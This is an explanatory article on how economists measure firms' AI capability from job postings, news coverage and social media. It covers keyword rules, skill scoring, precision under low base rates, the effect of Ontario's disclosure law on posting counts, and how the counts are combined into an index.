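# Measuring firms' AI capability from job postings, news coverage and social media

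## What AI capability means and why it is inferred from public records

A firm's AI capability is its ability to develop, manage and use artificial intelligence (AI) to get results. Economists and management researchers want to measure it to learn whether firms that are good at AI grow faster, hire differently or release more products than other firms. Outsiders cannot observe this ability directly, so researchers infer it from public records. They count job postings that ask for machine-learning skills, news reports about a company's AI work, and the company's own social media posts. Some then combine the counts into an index, a single number for each firm in each year.

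Company accounts have no line for AI ability. US accounting rules contain no standard specific to AI, according to Crowe's *How To Account for AI Spend Under U.S. GAAP* (2026), even though multiyear agreements for AI platforms commonly cost a company $1 million or more a year. Skill is harder to find in the accounts than spending. International rules let a firm record an intangible asset only if the asset is identifiable and the firm controls it, according to IAS Plus' *IAS 38*, and a firm has little control over data scientists, who can resign. Firms must also expense research spending immediately and, except for development costs, may not record intangible assets they generate themselves (Moore Global's *IAS 38 Intangible Assets*). US rules are unlikely to change soon. The Financial Accounting Standards Board voted in May 2026 against taking up a project on accounting for research and development,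 including the design and testing of AI tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Innovation Accounting Project Tabled for Now by US Board* (2026).

*Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (Goldschlag, 2026) describes the two main official American surveys that ask firms about AI, both run by the Census Bureau. The Annual Business Survey reaches between 300,000 and 850,000 businesses, but it includes AI questions only in some years, and its answers are about two years old on release. The Business Trends and Outlook Survey appears every two weeks, with a handful of AI questions and response rates of 10 to 15 percent. The bureau publishes totals, not the answers of named companies. It also withholds figures that might reveal confidential information, which is why about 28 percent of the state-level observations in the Business Trends and Outlook Survey are missing. A question on what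 firms spend on AI is due in the 2025 wave of a third survey, but in mid-2026 the latest available data from that survey were for 2023.

*Artificial Intelligence, Lean Startup Method, and Product Innovations* (Wang and Wu, 2025) uses public records to measure the AI capability of about 1,800 Chinese startups. About 600 are software companies, and the rest make physical products. Startups are an especially hard case because their revenue and profit are not public. Wang and Wu gathered each firm's job postings, its original articles on WeChat (China's most widely used social media platform) and news reports about it from more than 100 agencies. They counted the items that contained AI keywords and combined the three counts into one index. The data cover 10,641 firm-years from 2011 to 2020, where a firm-year is one company observed in one year. Wang and Wu used the index to study whether startups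 with more AI capability develop more new products.

### Capability, adoption, investment, exposure and attention

Definitions of AI capability differ in breadth but share the idea that owning the technology is not enough. Mikalef, Fjørtoft and Torvatn (2019) argued that a firm must also orchestrate and deploy the complementary resources that the technology needs. Mikalef and Gupta's *Artificial intelligence capability* (2021) made the concept measurable by identifying the resources that jointly create it. El Maghawry, who applied the concept to Egyptian firms, paraphrases it as the ability to choose, coordinate and use AI-specific resources. Wang and Wu define it more narrowly, as the extent to which a startup can use AI resources in research and development. On any of these definitions, two firms with identical software can differ widely in capability, for example if only one has clean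 data and staff who know where a model goes wrong.

Adoption means only that a firm uses AI, however well or badly. Even this is hard to establish because, as Goldschlag notes, employees may use AI informally or inside software that isn't labeled as AI. Adoption also distinguishes fewer firms than it once did. In a survey described in NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, roughly 70 percent of firms in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia had adopted AI. Some researchers define adoption differently. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, counts a firm as an adopter if its postings mention AI terms, and by that measure only about 6 percent of firms had adopted AI by late 2025. The samples also differ, but much of the gap must come from firms that use AI without mentioning it in job postings.

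Investment means the money and people that a firm commits to AI. In *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024) measured it as the share of a firm's workers with AI skills. They identified these workers by searching a database of 535 million people's job histories. Investment is an input, and a firm can spend heavily on AI but get few results, so a measure of investment is at best indirect evidence of capability.

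Exposure is the odd one out, because a firm can have a great deal of it without doing anything. It describes how far AI could do the firm's work. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, give a formal definition for an establishment, meaning a single workplace:

exposure = labour spent on tasks that AI can now perform ÷ labour spent on all tasks

They take both quantities from before the advance in AI. If 10 of an office's 40 equally busy employees did work that AI can now do, the office's exposure is 0.25, whether or not it ever buys any AI. Acemoglu and colleagues estimated exposure from the occupations that each establishment was hiring for in 2010–12. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure, about the difference between finance and mining, was associated with 15 percent more AI vacancies. Exposure therefore helps to predict adoption, but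 *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) points out that use also depends on workers' perceptions, company policy and the labour market. The study found that exposure to machine learning from before generative AI did not explain who uses generative AI now.

Job postings can be used to measure a firm's exposure to AI as well as its AI capability, and the two are easy to confuse. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) computes a firm's overlap with AI by averaging over the occupations in its postings. A law firm that advertises for 50 paralegals could score high on such a measure even if none of its advertisements mention AI. The terms also overlap. Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026), in *Who Delegates to AI?*, distinguish four layers: what AI can do, what existing tools make available, what workers use, and what workers have handed over to AI by building it into a workflow.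 They call the first layer "capability exposure", but "capability" here refers to the technology rather than the firm.

Attention, finally, is how much a firm and others say about its AI. It may closely match the firm's real AI work or far exceed it. Some of the excess is AI washing, the dishonest exaggeration or invention of AI activity. Babina (2026) reviews the available datasets in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* and warns that some measure realised activity while others measure investors' perceptions, and that the choice between them can change a study's conclusions.

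### Four firms

Four invented companies show how far the concepts can come apart.

| Firm | Adoption | Investment | Exposure | Attention | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence buyer: an accountancy practice that buys chatbot licences and hires no specialists | Yes | Small | High | Little | Depends on how well the staff use the tool |
| Unfilled advertiser: a furniture maker that advertises AI jobs and never fills them | No | Planned only | Low | Some, from its own advertisements | None |
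| AI vendor: a company that sells image-recognition software and does its own paperwork by hand | In its products only | High | High in the office | High | High in product development, none in administration |
| Secret user: a trading firm that runs on its own models and says nothing about them | Yes | High | High | None | High |

An accountancy practice that buys chatbot licences scores close to zero on an index of public records, which may or may not be a fair measure of its AI capability. Acemoglu and colleagues identify AI activity through vacancies for in-house AI workers, and they concede that a firm that outsources the work will look less active than it is. Babina and colleagues tested this by adding the use of external AI software to their measure and got very similar results, but their data end in 2018, before today's chatbot licences were available. Other records would show the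 practice's use of AI. *AI, Productivity, Innovation* (Acharya, Shao and Xu, 2026) measures adoption from records of the software installed at each site, and the expense-management company Ramp counts the businesses that pay for AI services.

By contrast, job postings overstate the furniture maker's capability, because each advertisement raises its score. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026), which uses a near-complete collection of US online postings, states that posting counts measure hiring demand and do not necessarily reflect actual hiring. Babina and colleagues built one measure from postings and another from the résumés of people already in the job, and found the two highly correlated among listed US companies. This is reassuring about the average firm in their sample, but less so about startups, where two or three vacancies can make up a year's AI hiring.

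Whether the AI vendor deserves its high score depends on what the index is used to study. Acemoglu and colleagues wanted to study firms that use AI, so they dropped the information and professional services sectors, which are its main suppliers. Wang and Wu kept such firms, which is right for their purpose because they study product development, and more than 95 percent of the AI-related postings in their sample mention product development or research. Someone who used the same index to study office productivity would misinterpret the vendor's score.

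Wang and Wu worry about cases like the trading firm. A firm that uses a technology but never mentions it in a posting, an article or a news report looks like a non-user. They think this error is more likely than a high score for a firm that knows little, and conclude that their estimates probably understate the true effects. They make this argument about another variable, the use of early product tests with customers, and say only that the same reasoning may apply to AI. The argument also covers only firms that use a technology without mentioning it, so it doesn't address the furniture maker, whose score is too high.

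### The statistical terms

AI capability is what statisticians call a latent construct, a quantity they take to be real but can only infer from its signs. Mathematical ability is a familiar example. Researchers use exam marks as a proxy for it, meaning something observable that they measure in its place. Other factors always affect a proxy. Exam marks also reflect coaching and how well a student slept, and counts of AI job postings also reflect how fast a firm is growing and how it words its advertisements.

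Wang and Wu arrange their data as a firm-year panel, a table with one row for each company in each year. With 10,641 rows for about 1,800 startups, the average company appears in about six years of the ten, mostly because many of the companies did not exist at the start. Their basic regression, a method that fits an equation to such a table, has this form:

new products next year = constant + b × AI index this year + controls + firm effect + year effect + error

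The regression coefficient b is the difference in next year's new products associated with a one-point difference in the index, with the other terms in the equation held constant. For total new products at software companies, b is 1.02, so one more point is associated with about one more software copyright application the following year. The controls are measured firm characteristics such as the number of employees, patents, funding rounds and job postings of all kinds. The year effect removes changes that affected all the firms at once, such as a national investment boom.

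Firm fixed effects compare each company only with itself over time. This removes the influence of everything permanent about a firm, including its industry and its founders' backgrounds, whether or not anyone has measured it. Suppose one startup scores 4 on the index and registers 20 products, then two years later scores 6 and registers 22. Another scores 1 and registers 5 products in both years. On average, the first startup has 16 more products and scores 4 points higher than the second, a difference of 4 products per point, but it may simply have had better founders all along. Comparing each startup only with itself leaves 2 extra products for 2 extra points, or 1 per point.

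Fixed effects do not remove confounders that change over time. A startup that closes a large funding round may advertise for AI engineers and launch more products in the same year, with only the money linking the two. Wang and Wu control for funding, but they cannot control for every such event. Fixed effects also do not correct a bad proxy. When the furniture maker starts to advertise its AI jobs, its score rises although its ability has not changed, and the regression includes that rise as if it were a real gain.

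### The case for using public records

The main alternative is to survey managers, and Mikalef and Gupta developed a questionnaire for this purpose. A good questionnaire can cover matters that don't appear in job advertisements, such as how well managers and technical staff work together. But it depends on managers who are willing to answer and able to judge their own firm. Surveys also take considerable effort. Goldschlag describes one of about 6,000 senior executives in four countries that required a collaboration between the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, the Bank of England, the Deutsche Bundesbank and an Australian university. By contrast, once a researcher has a collection of postings or articles, measuring another thousand firms takes little extra work.

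Public records also let researchers study past years. No one can now reliably survey what startups were doing with AI in 2013, and many of those startups have closed. Their job postings and the news articles about them, where archives have kept them, still carry their original dates. Acemoglu and colleagues had vacancies for 2007 and for every year from 2010 to 2018, whereas the Annual Business Survey first asked about AI-related technologies in 2018. Researchers need records covering that many years to study effects that take years to appear. Babina and colleagues, who regard the lack of comprehensive data on adoption as the key obstacle in the field, found that firms' growth responded two to three years after they invested in AI.

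Job postings and news reports name the company, so a researcher can link them to its patents, funding or sales, which the published tables of an official survey do not allow. They also cover private companies that publish no accounts, which may be their decisive advantage for studying the 1,800 startups. Commercial collections have drawbacks, however. Goldschlag warns that a data company's customers seldom represent all businesses, and that the company can stop publishing its figures whenever customers stop paying.

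Babina and colleagues argue for using job data because AI relies so heavily on human expertise that a firm's AI-skilled staff are a good guide to its investment in AI. This argument was strong in the 2010s, when a company that wanted machine learning usually had to hire people who could build it. It is weaker now that an accountancy practice can subscribe to a capable model. Researchers still use job data but have combined it with other measures. *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* (2025), which cites Wang and Wu as a precedent, measures capability by adding together the AI share of a firm's postings, its AI-related assets and its attention to AI, measured by how often it mentions AI.

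## Deciding which postings, articles and posts count as AI-related

To build any index from public records, researchers must first decide whether each posting, article or post counts as AI-related. Over ten years, 1,800 startups produce far more text than a research team can read, so researchers write a rule and have a computer apply it. The simplest rule is to check the text for words on a list. More elaborate rules score the skills requested in a posting or use a model trained on examples to classify the text.

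### Keyword lists

Wang and Wu use a list of 16 keyword entries. Some name the field or its branches: artificial intelligence, machine learning (ML), deep learning (DL), computer vision (CV), natural language processing (NLP), and supervised and unsupervised learning. Others name neural networks and three varieties of them (CNN, RNN and LSTM), or software for building models (XGBoost, TensorFlow, Keras and ND4J). The list includes Chinese equivalents for most of the English terms. A document counts as one AI mention if its summary text contains any of these keywords, regardless of how many it contains.

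A program that searches for a keyword also finds it inside longer strings of letters. "AI" occurs in "AIC", and "ML" occurs in "HTML", which almost any web developer has to know. Wang and Wu looked for such cases by hand and removed them. A common automatic fix is to accept a keyword only if it has a space or punctuation mark on each side. However, Chinese has no spaces between words, and much standard software treats a Chinese character as part of the adjoining word, so a carelessly written boundary rule would miss the "AI" in "AI工程师" (AI engineer).

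Boundary rules don't help when the whole word is ambiguous. CV also means curriculum vitae, which many job postings ask for, and CNN is also an American news channel. Meisenbacher and Norlander (2026), in *Building a Custom Taxonomy of AI Skills and Tasks*, give the example of "torch", which is both a machine-learning library and a welder's tool.

Longer keyword lists catch more real AI work but also produce more false matches. Meisenbacher and Norlander merged the lists from seven earlier sources into one of 590 keywords and ran it over 32 million US job postings from 2024 and 2025. It matched 5.58 million sentences. To remove noise and non-AI jobs, they discarded every sentence from a posting with fewer than three matches, which left 251,000 sentences, less than 5 percent. This strict filter suited their purpose, which was to collect clean text for building a catalogue of AI skills. A researcher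 counting AI mentions per firm must also choose whether to require one match or three, and the resulting index could look very different.

In *AI Adoption and Firm Performance*, Alekseeva, Giné and colleagues (2020) use a fixed list of AI skills, including "image processing", "speech recognition" and "IBM Watson". They call their measure conservative, perhaps a lower bound on adoption, because it excludes postings that name no skill directly linked to AI.

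### Scoring skills by the skills that appear beside them

Someone has to choose the words on a list, and the choice is hardest for skills that have some connection with AI but many other uses. Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Firms' Technology Use with Employees' Job Data*, let the data settle these cases. They started from US postings in which a data company, Burning Glass Technologies, had already identified the required skills. They named four core skills (artificial intelligence, machine learning, natural language processing and computer vision) and gave every other skill a score:

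score of a skill = postings that require the skill and at least one core skill ÷ all postings that require the skill

A skill's score is the share of postings asking for it that also ask for a core skill. TensorFlow scores 0.90, deep learning 0.86, logistic regression 0.26, Python 0.12, communication skills 0.003 and lawn mowing zero. Of about 14,000 skills, only 68 score above 0.7.

A posting counts as AI-related if the average score of all its required skills exceeds 0.1. One example posting asks for eight skills. Machine learning scores 1, text mining 0.63, and MapReduce, a tool for processing large datasets, 0.29. Hadoop scores 0.21 and data mining 0.16, while software engineering, research and communication skills together score 0.05. The eight scores add up to 2.34, so the average is 0.29 and the posting qualifies. An advertisement for a "Developer Programs Engineer" that mentions TensorFlow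 among eight more general skills averages 0.15 and also qualifies.

Averaging protects against stray mentions, but it makes the result depend on how many skills an employer lists. A posting that requires machine learning and ten skills that score zero averages 1/11, or about 0.09, and is excluded, although the same job would count if the employer listed fewer of the other skills.

Scoring also shows that some seemingly obvious keywords are only loosely tied to AI. "Speech recognition" is on the list that Alekseeva and colleagues use, but Babina and colleagues give it a score of only 0.22, meaning that nearly four in five postings that asked for it asked for none of the core skills. Alekseeva and colleagues object that the scoring method credits skills that often accompany AI but are used mainly for other work. Jobs with the title "Big Data Hadoop Consultant" average 0.21, twice the cut-off,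 although Hadoop is a system for storing and processing large datasets and many of its users never train a model.

Wang and Wu could not have applied this method directly to news reports and WeChat articles, which have no list of required skills. They would have needed to score ordinary words instead.

### Trained classifiers and language models

A classifier learns the rule from documents that people have labelled. Wang and Wu labelled 1,000 AI-related texts by hand according to whether the firm was using AI to discover something new or to optimise an existing process. A neural network trained on these labels was 99 percent accurate on texts held back for testing. Wang and Wu still used keywords, because keywords are simpler and easier to interpret, and the results were consistent. The network only sorted texts that the keyword list had already accepted as AI-related, so its accuracy is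 no evidence about the AI index and would have been the same if the list had missed half the relevant documents.

Classifiers can also handle very large collections and many categories at once. Chen, Sun and Yuan (2026) trained one to match the requirements in 14 million vacancies at listed Chinese firms to the entries in ESCO, the European Union's classification of skills and occupations.

A researcher who uses a large language model can write the rule in plain words. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, has a model score job titles from 0 to 100 for how clearly they indicate AI work. The instructions warn against treating "first aid", which contains the letters "ai", or "Business Intelligence" as AI work, and state that "Data Scientist" alone does not indicate AI.

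Researchers disagree about which jobs count as AI-related. Indeed Hiring Lab includes "Data Science" among the key terms of its AI tracker, so a data scientist's job counts. Postings for a "Lead Data Scientist" score 0.19 on average under Babina and colleagues' method, and generally count too. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says existing approaches either include too many jobs that are only adjacent to AI or miss new kinds of technical work. It counts only roles that contribute directly to the technical development of AI systems. No classifier can resolve this disagreement, because it is about what researchers want to count.

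### Precision, recall and rare events

Once the definition of "AI-related" is settled, precision and recall measure how well a rule applies it. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are AI-related, and recall is the share of AI-related documents that the rule flags. A rule that flags every document has perfect recall but very low precision.

When few postings are AI-related, a keyword list with a low false-positive rate can still be wrong about most of the postings it flags. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 postings are truly AI-related, and a list flags 90 percent of them and 2 percent of the other 9,800. It flags 180 postings correctly and 196 incorrectly, so its precision, the share of flagged postings that are truly AI-related, is 180/376, or 48 percent.

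The trouble comes from the rarity of AI postings, which statisticians call a low base rate. The same list does much better where AI postings are common:

| Truly AI-related, of 10,000 | True hits | False hits | Total count | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 199 | 244 | 18% |
| 200 | 180 | 196 | 376 | 48% |
| 540 | 486 | 189 | 675 | 72% |
| 2,000 | 1,800 | 160 | 1,960 | 92% |

Indeed Hiring Lab's *US Labor Market Trends* (2026) reports that 5.4 percent of US postings contained AI-related terms at the end of April 2026, which is close to the third row if all those postings were genuine. The share was far lower in the 2010s, the years that Wang and Wu study. Between the first row and the third, genuine AI postings rise almost elevenfold, but the number of flagged postings rises less than threefold because many of those in the first row are false hits. A list with constant error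 rates can therefore understate how fast AI hiring grew.

False hits also inflate the AI counts of firms that advertise a lot. A retailer that places 1,000 advertisements, none of them involving AI, collects about 20 false hits at a rate of 2 percent. A small laboratory needs 22 genuine AI advertisements to reach the same count. Alekseeva and colleagues divide the AI postings by all of the firm's postings, so the error is roughly two percentage points for every firm. Wang and Wu use counts but control for the total number of job postings in their regressions, which should remove much of this effect.

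Published accuracy figures can mislead for the same reason. *AI Is Turning Too Human* (2026), which studies what teenagers post about AI on social media, reports a precision of 91.5 percent and a recall of 85.5 percent for its keyword list, checked against 297 hand-coded posts. The list wrongly flagged 8.3 percent of the unrelated posts. Precision was high largely because about half of the 297 posts were about AI. With the same error rates and 200 AI postings among 10,000, the list would produce 171 correct matches and 813 false ones, a precision of 17 percent. The study's figures are suitable for its own sample but not for job postings.

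A researcher can estimate precision by reading a sample of the flagged documents. Estimating recall takes much more reading. In the worked example, the list misses 20 AI postings among 9,624 unflagged ones, so someone who read a random 500 of the unflagged postings would expect to find about one.

The evidence is mixed on whether models that take account of meaning do better than keyword lists. *The Algorithmic Barrier* (2026) compares the two in a simulation of recruitment screening, where matching by meaning raised recall from 0.52 to 0.90 but lowered precision from 0.90 to 0.61. The simulation deliberately varied the wording of the applications, which puts keyword matching at a disadvantage. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) reports the reverse pattern in sorting notes of a central bank's talks with companies by topic. The language model was more selective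 than the keyword list and had lower recall, and the paper recommends it to users who want to avoid false positives.

Much of the difference comes from where the researcher sets the cut-off. In *The Algorithmic Barrier*, raising the similarity threshold from 0.30 to 0.70 reduced recall from 1.00 to 0.11 and increased precision from 0.50 to 0.96. Language models can be very precise on narrow questions. Azamnouri et al. (2026), in *The Human Side of ML Engineering*, used one to judge whether employers ask for communication skills in machine-learning postings, with a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.86. But the test covered only about 50 postings, most of which included such a request, so it is weak evidence of how well a model would find a few AI jobs among thousands of others.

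### Where false matches come from

Many false matches come from the habits of a particular firm or its suppliers, and these can make all of the firm's postings seem more AI-related at once. Random errors would do limited harm because they would add only noise to an index.

If a firm describes itself as "AI-first" in the standard opening paragraph of its job advertisements, all its postings mention AI, including those for drivers and receptionists. When Indeed Hiring Lab sorted AI-related postings by theme, 52.1 percent mentioned explicit development or use of AI. Roughly 25 percent had no clear theme. Indeed Hiring Lab attributes many of these to shallow name-dropping, but allows that some of the companies may be trying to introduce AI without explaining how. Such mentions may therefore be weak evidence that a firm is adopting AI, but they are hardly evidence of AI skill.

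Some of the text in job postings comes from the employer's software vendor. Lever sells software for managing job applications. According to its *AI Disclaimer Statement*, every customer that uses any of its AI features automatically gets a notice on its job postings and careers site telling applicants that AI may be used in hiring. The customer can reword the notice but can't leave it empty. *Senior Project Manager*, a sample posting on Lever's site, asks for experience with Microsoft Office and with managing several projects, then ends with a notice that the company may use "artificial intelligence (AI) tools" to review applications. A search of the full text would classify this posting as an AI job.

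Wang and Wu search only summary texts, which may exclude notices at the foot of a page. Babina and colleagues' scoring method should also mostly avoid counting such notices, provided that the data company does not mistake a notice for a required skill. Meisenbacher and Norlander's requirement of three matches would remove most postings whose only AI term is in the boilerplate, but it would also remove a developer posting whose only AI term is TensorFlow. If a notice's standard wording is known, it is simpler to delete it before searching.

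### The Ontario disclosure law

The largest documented case of such contamination comes from Canada. According to Indeed Hiring Lab, the share of Ontario job postings that mentioned AI-related terms rose from 9 percent in October 2025 to 28 percent in May 2026. This increase could be mistaken for a tripling of employers' demand for AI skills.

Mentions of AI in Ontario job postings started to climb shortly before 1 January 2026, as employers prepared to comply with a disclosure law, and rose sharply once it was in force. Since that date, Ontario employers with at least 25 employees have had to disclose in any publicly advertised posting whether they use AI to screen, assess or select applicants (Wilson, 2026, *Ontario*).

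The pattern across occupations fits an effect of the law much better than a boom in demand for AI skills. AI mentions rose in all 48 occupations that Indeed Hiring Lab tracks, with a median increase of 18 percentage points. Such a boom should have been strongest in technology, but AI mentions there rose about as much as average, and they rose more in pharmacy, retail and home health. They changed little in postings from hair salons and dental offices, which are often too small for the law to apply. Indeed Hiring Lab also found that some of the sectors with the largest increases in AI mentions had the largest increases in pay information, which Ontario began to require at the same time.

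Canada was the only tracked country where AI mentions rose by more than 4 percentage points after October. If Ontario had matched the fastest-rising of the other countries, its share would have risen by at most 4 points instead of 19. In the rest of Canada, the share rose from 4 to 12 percent, partly because large retailers used the same notices in their advertisements there. The disclosure law therefore accounts for most of the tripling, and Indeed Hiring Lab now describes its Ontario figure as primarily a measure of AI use in recruitment.

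The new mentions give a study of adoption useful information that earlier postings left out. An employer that discloses AI screening has adopted AI, at least in its personnel department, and quite possibly did so before it had to disclose it. But the same count would mislead anyone measuring a startup's ability to build AI products. And because the law requires employers to state whether they use AI, even a statement that an employer does not use it would contain the keyword.

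### Vocabulary drift

In Ontario, existing words changed meaning in job postings, but more often the field acquires new words. A list fixed before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 is unlikely to contain "ChatGPT", "large language model", "prompt engineering" or "Copilot". It will still catch a posting that mentions "generative AI", because of the word "AI", but it will miss one for a marketing assistant who is comfortable with ChatGPT. *AI Is Turning Too Human* added "Copilot" and other terms to its first list after finding relevant posts that the list had missed.

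Wang and Wu's data end in 2020, before the largest change, but their list still fits some years of the decade better than others. TensorFlow and Keras were released in 2015, so no posting from 2012 could mention them. A startup doing sophisticated work in 2012 under the name "data mining" would have scored nothing for it. The year effects in their regressions remove the part of this error that all firms share, but not the additional error for firms whose specialists used the older vocabulary more than others did.

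Adding the new terms creates a different problem, because a salesperson who can use a chatbot then counts the same as an engineer who can build a model. Suppose a company places 10 advertisements for machine-learning engineers in 2021, and in 2024 places 10 more, plus 8 for sales staff who can use ChatGPT. The old list gives 10 AI mentions in each year, while the extended list gives 10 and then 18, an increase of 80 percent. The old list misses the company's wider use of AI in 2024, but the extended list counts it the same way as hiring more engineers. The problem is worse if the researcher applies the extended list to the new data without rerunning it on the old.

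One solution is to separate generative AI terms from predictive AI terms. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) does this with a dictionary of 213 terms in six categories, and a job can belong to several categories at once. A researcher can then compare predictive AI across the whole period and report generative AI as a new series. *Organizational Technology Ladders* similarly measures generative AI alone, using labels that the data company Lightcast attaches to postings from 2023 and 2024. This measure therefore depends on Lightcast's choice of terms.

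Skill scoring adapts more easily than a fixed list, as Alekseeva and colleagues concede about their own. If employers start to ask for "large language models" alongside machine learning, the new skill gets a high score without anyone adding it. But the scores depend on how common the core skills are. As employers ask for AI in more jobs of every kind, the scores of ordinary skills rise too, and a cut-off of 0.1 becomes easier to pass. In the extreme case, Ontario, more than a quarter of all postings would appear to require AI if a data company mistook the screening notices for required skills, and a typical skill with no connection to AI could score well above 0.1.

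## Combining the counts into one index

Once a rule has sorted the documents, each startup in Wang and Wu's data has three counts for every year: its AI job postings, its AI articles on WeChat and the AI news reports about it. To combine these into one index, a researcher has to decide how long an old mention should count, whether to adjust for the firm's size, how to put the sources on a common scale and how much weight to give each. Any of these choices can change which firms look capable.

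### From yearly counts to a stock

A firm that hired ten machine-learning engineers last year and none this year has not lost its ability to use AI. Researchers therefore often let mentions pile up into a stock and write off part of the old stock each year. Wang and Wu write off 15 percent:

S(t) = 0.85 × S(t−1) + new mentions in year t

Here S(t) is the stock in year t. A firm with ten postings in one year and none in the next two has stocks of 10, 8.5 and 7.2, and half of the original ten is gone after a little over four years. A firm that adds the same number of mentions every year approaches a stock of 6.7 times that number. The stock therefore favors older firms. A firm with three mentions a year for eight years has a stock of about 15, while a two-year-old firm with six mentions a year has about 11.

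The 15 percent rate comes from research on patents. Wang and Wu took it from *AI on Drugs* (Lou and Wu, 2021), which also measures AI capability, in biotechnology and pharmaceutical companies. Lou and Wu apply the formula to each company's AI patents, but they describe their job-posting measure simply as the number of AI postings per firm and year. In *Artificial Intelligence and Skills*, Chen, Sun and Yuan (2026) also apply 15 percent to AI patents. They call it standard practice in innovation research and report that their results hold at other rates. These papers don't show that 15 percent suits job postings, let alone WeChat articles.

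For job postings, the rate is at least plausible. A filled vacancy brings in an employee who may stay for several years, and a firm could reasonably lose 15 percent of such employees a year. A suitable rate for news is harder to choose. It should depend on how long the ability behind a report lasts, even though readers forget most reports within weeks. News that a startup has built its own speech-recognition system is evidence of a skill that should last for years, but news that it intends to embrace AI is weak evidence even on the day it appears. All AI mentions should arguably be written off faster than patents, because the techniques change so quickly that experience from 2014 may have been worth little by 2020.

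The annual depreciation rate can decide which of two firms ranks higher. Suppose one startup collects 20 mentions in 2015 and none afterwards, and another collects its first 10 in 2019. At 15 percent, the first startup still leads in 2019, with a stock of 10.4 against the second's 10. At 30 percent, the first startup's stock is down to 4.8, less than half the second's.

Using a stock also changes what a regression with firm fixed effects measures, because it relies on changes within each firm. The yearly change in the stock equals new mentions minus 15 percent of the old stock. A startup with a stock of 40 therefore needs six new mentions a year to stay at 40. If it keeps a good team but advertises only four AI jobs a year, it appears to be getting slightly worse. A startup that closes its AI department loses only 15 percent of its score in the first year.

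An established company's stock in the first year of the data depends on what the company did before then. Lou and Wu study the years from 2010 but use patents from 1995 onwards to calculate the opening stocks. Wang and Wu can start each stock at zero because the startups they study were all founded in 2011 or later.

### Counts or shares

Suppose an electronics manufacturer advertises 1,000 jobs, 40 of which involve AI, and a robotics startup advertises 20 jobs, 8 of which involve AI. The manufacturer has more AI postings, but they make up only 4 percent of its total, compared with 40 percent for the startup.

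Either ranking can be right, depending on what a study measures. Forty AI specialists can build more products than eight, so it makes sense to count specialists in a study that counts new products. A study of output per worker should instead use the share of the workforce with AI skills. *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity*, by Zeng, Wang and Sun, examines revenue per employee and total factor productivity (output relative to all the inputs a firm uses) at more than 3,000 listed Chinese companies, so it uses the AI share of job postings. But its index also includes the number of AI-related words in the management discussion section of the annual report and the value of the firm's AI assets. Both tend to grow with the company, although the regressions control for total assets.

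Shares have their own weakness in small firms. A startup that advertises two jobs, one of them for a data scientist, scores 50 percent, and if it advertises no jobs, its share is undefined. This may be reason enough to prefer counts for young companies.

Wang and Wu use counts, and controlling for total job posts does not turn these into shares. With the total held constant, ten more AI postings have the same predicted effect at a firm that advertises 1,000 jobs as at one that advertises 20. Those ten postings would raise the AI share by one percentage point at the first firm and by 50 percentage points at the second.

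The control also works only inside the regression. The index itself still depends on how much a firm recruits, and its correlation with total job posts is 0.41. This may explain why software companies, which one would expect to be stronger in AI, average −0.11 on the index in Wang and Wu's summary statistics, while companies that make physical products average 0.04. The makers of physical products advertise more jobs in total, about 167 on average compared with 113. Using the index on its own to rank startups would therefore mean ranking them partly by how much they recruit.

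The other two sources have no matching control, since the regressions include neither a firm's total number of WeChat articles nor the total number of news reports about it. A startup that publishes daily will mention AI more often than one that publishes monthly, even if both devote the same share of their articles to it. Wang and Wu collected the full history of every WeChat account, so they could have calculated this share or controlled for the total.

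### Putting the sources on a common scale

Adding raw counts would let the source with the largest variation dominate the total. If firms differ by hundreds of WeChat articles but only a handful of news reports, the sum mostly reflects WeChat coverage. Researchers therefore standardise each source first, subtracting its sample mean and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread. The resulting z-score is 0 for an average firm-year and 1 for a firm-year one standard deviation above the average.

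A z-score describes a firm's position within a sample. If Wang and Wu had added 500 AI laboratories to their data, a startup that had scored 0 would have dropped below 0 without changing at all. Indices from different studies are therefore not comparable. A score of 1 among Chinese startups may represent far less AI work than a score of 1 among drug companies.

Standardising changes the units but not the shape of the distribution. Counts of mentions typically have a long tail, and the highest value of Wang and Wu's index is 14.6 standard deviations above the mean. Zeng and colleagues take logarithms of the word counts and asset values before standardising them. This reduces the influence of a few very vocal companies, because on a logarithmic scale going from 5 to 10 mentions counts as much as going from 50 to 100.

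### Adding z-scores or taking a principal component

The simplest way to combine standardised sources is to add them. Lou and Wu have two, the stock of AI patents and the number of AI job postings, and their formula is

AI innovation capability = norm(norm(AI patents) + norm(AI skills))

where "norm" means standardising and "AI skills" is the number of AI postings. The outer step puts the total back on a scale with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Zeng and colleagues, who cite Lou and Wu as their model, add up three z-scores.

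Wang and Wu instead take the first principal component, which is also a weighted sum of the three sources, but with weights calculated from the data. The method chooses the weights that give the sum the largest variance (the square of the standard deviation), which spreads the firms out as much as possible. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise making all the weights bigger would increase the variance.

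In one special case the answer is easy to work out by hand. Call the weights a, b and c, and suppose that every pair of sources has the same positive correlation r. The variance of the weighted sum is then

a² + b² + c² + 2r(ab + ac + bc) = 1 + 2r(ab + ac + bc)

The bracket is largest when the three weights are equal, at about 0.58 each. It then equals 1, so the component's variance is 1 + 2r. Three standardised variables have a total variance of 3, so the component accounts for (1 + 2r)/3 of it. At r = 0.2 this share is 47 percent, only modestly above the 33 percent that three uncorrelated sources would give. At r = 0.8 it is 87 percent.

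When every pair of sources has the same correlation, the principal component and the sum of z-scores are the same index after rescaling. Two positively correlated sources always get equal weights in the principal component, so Lou and Wu would have obtained the same index from either method.

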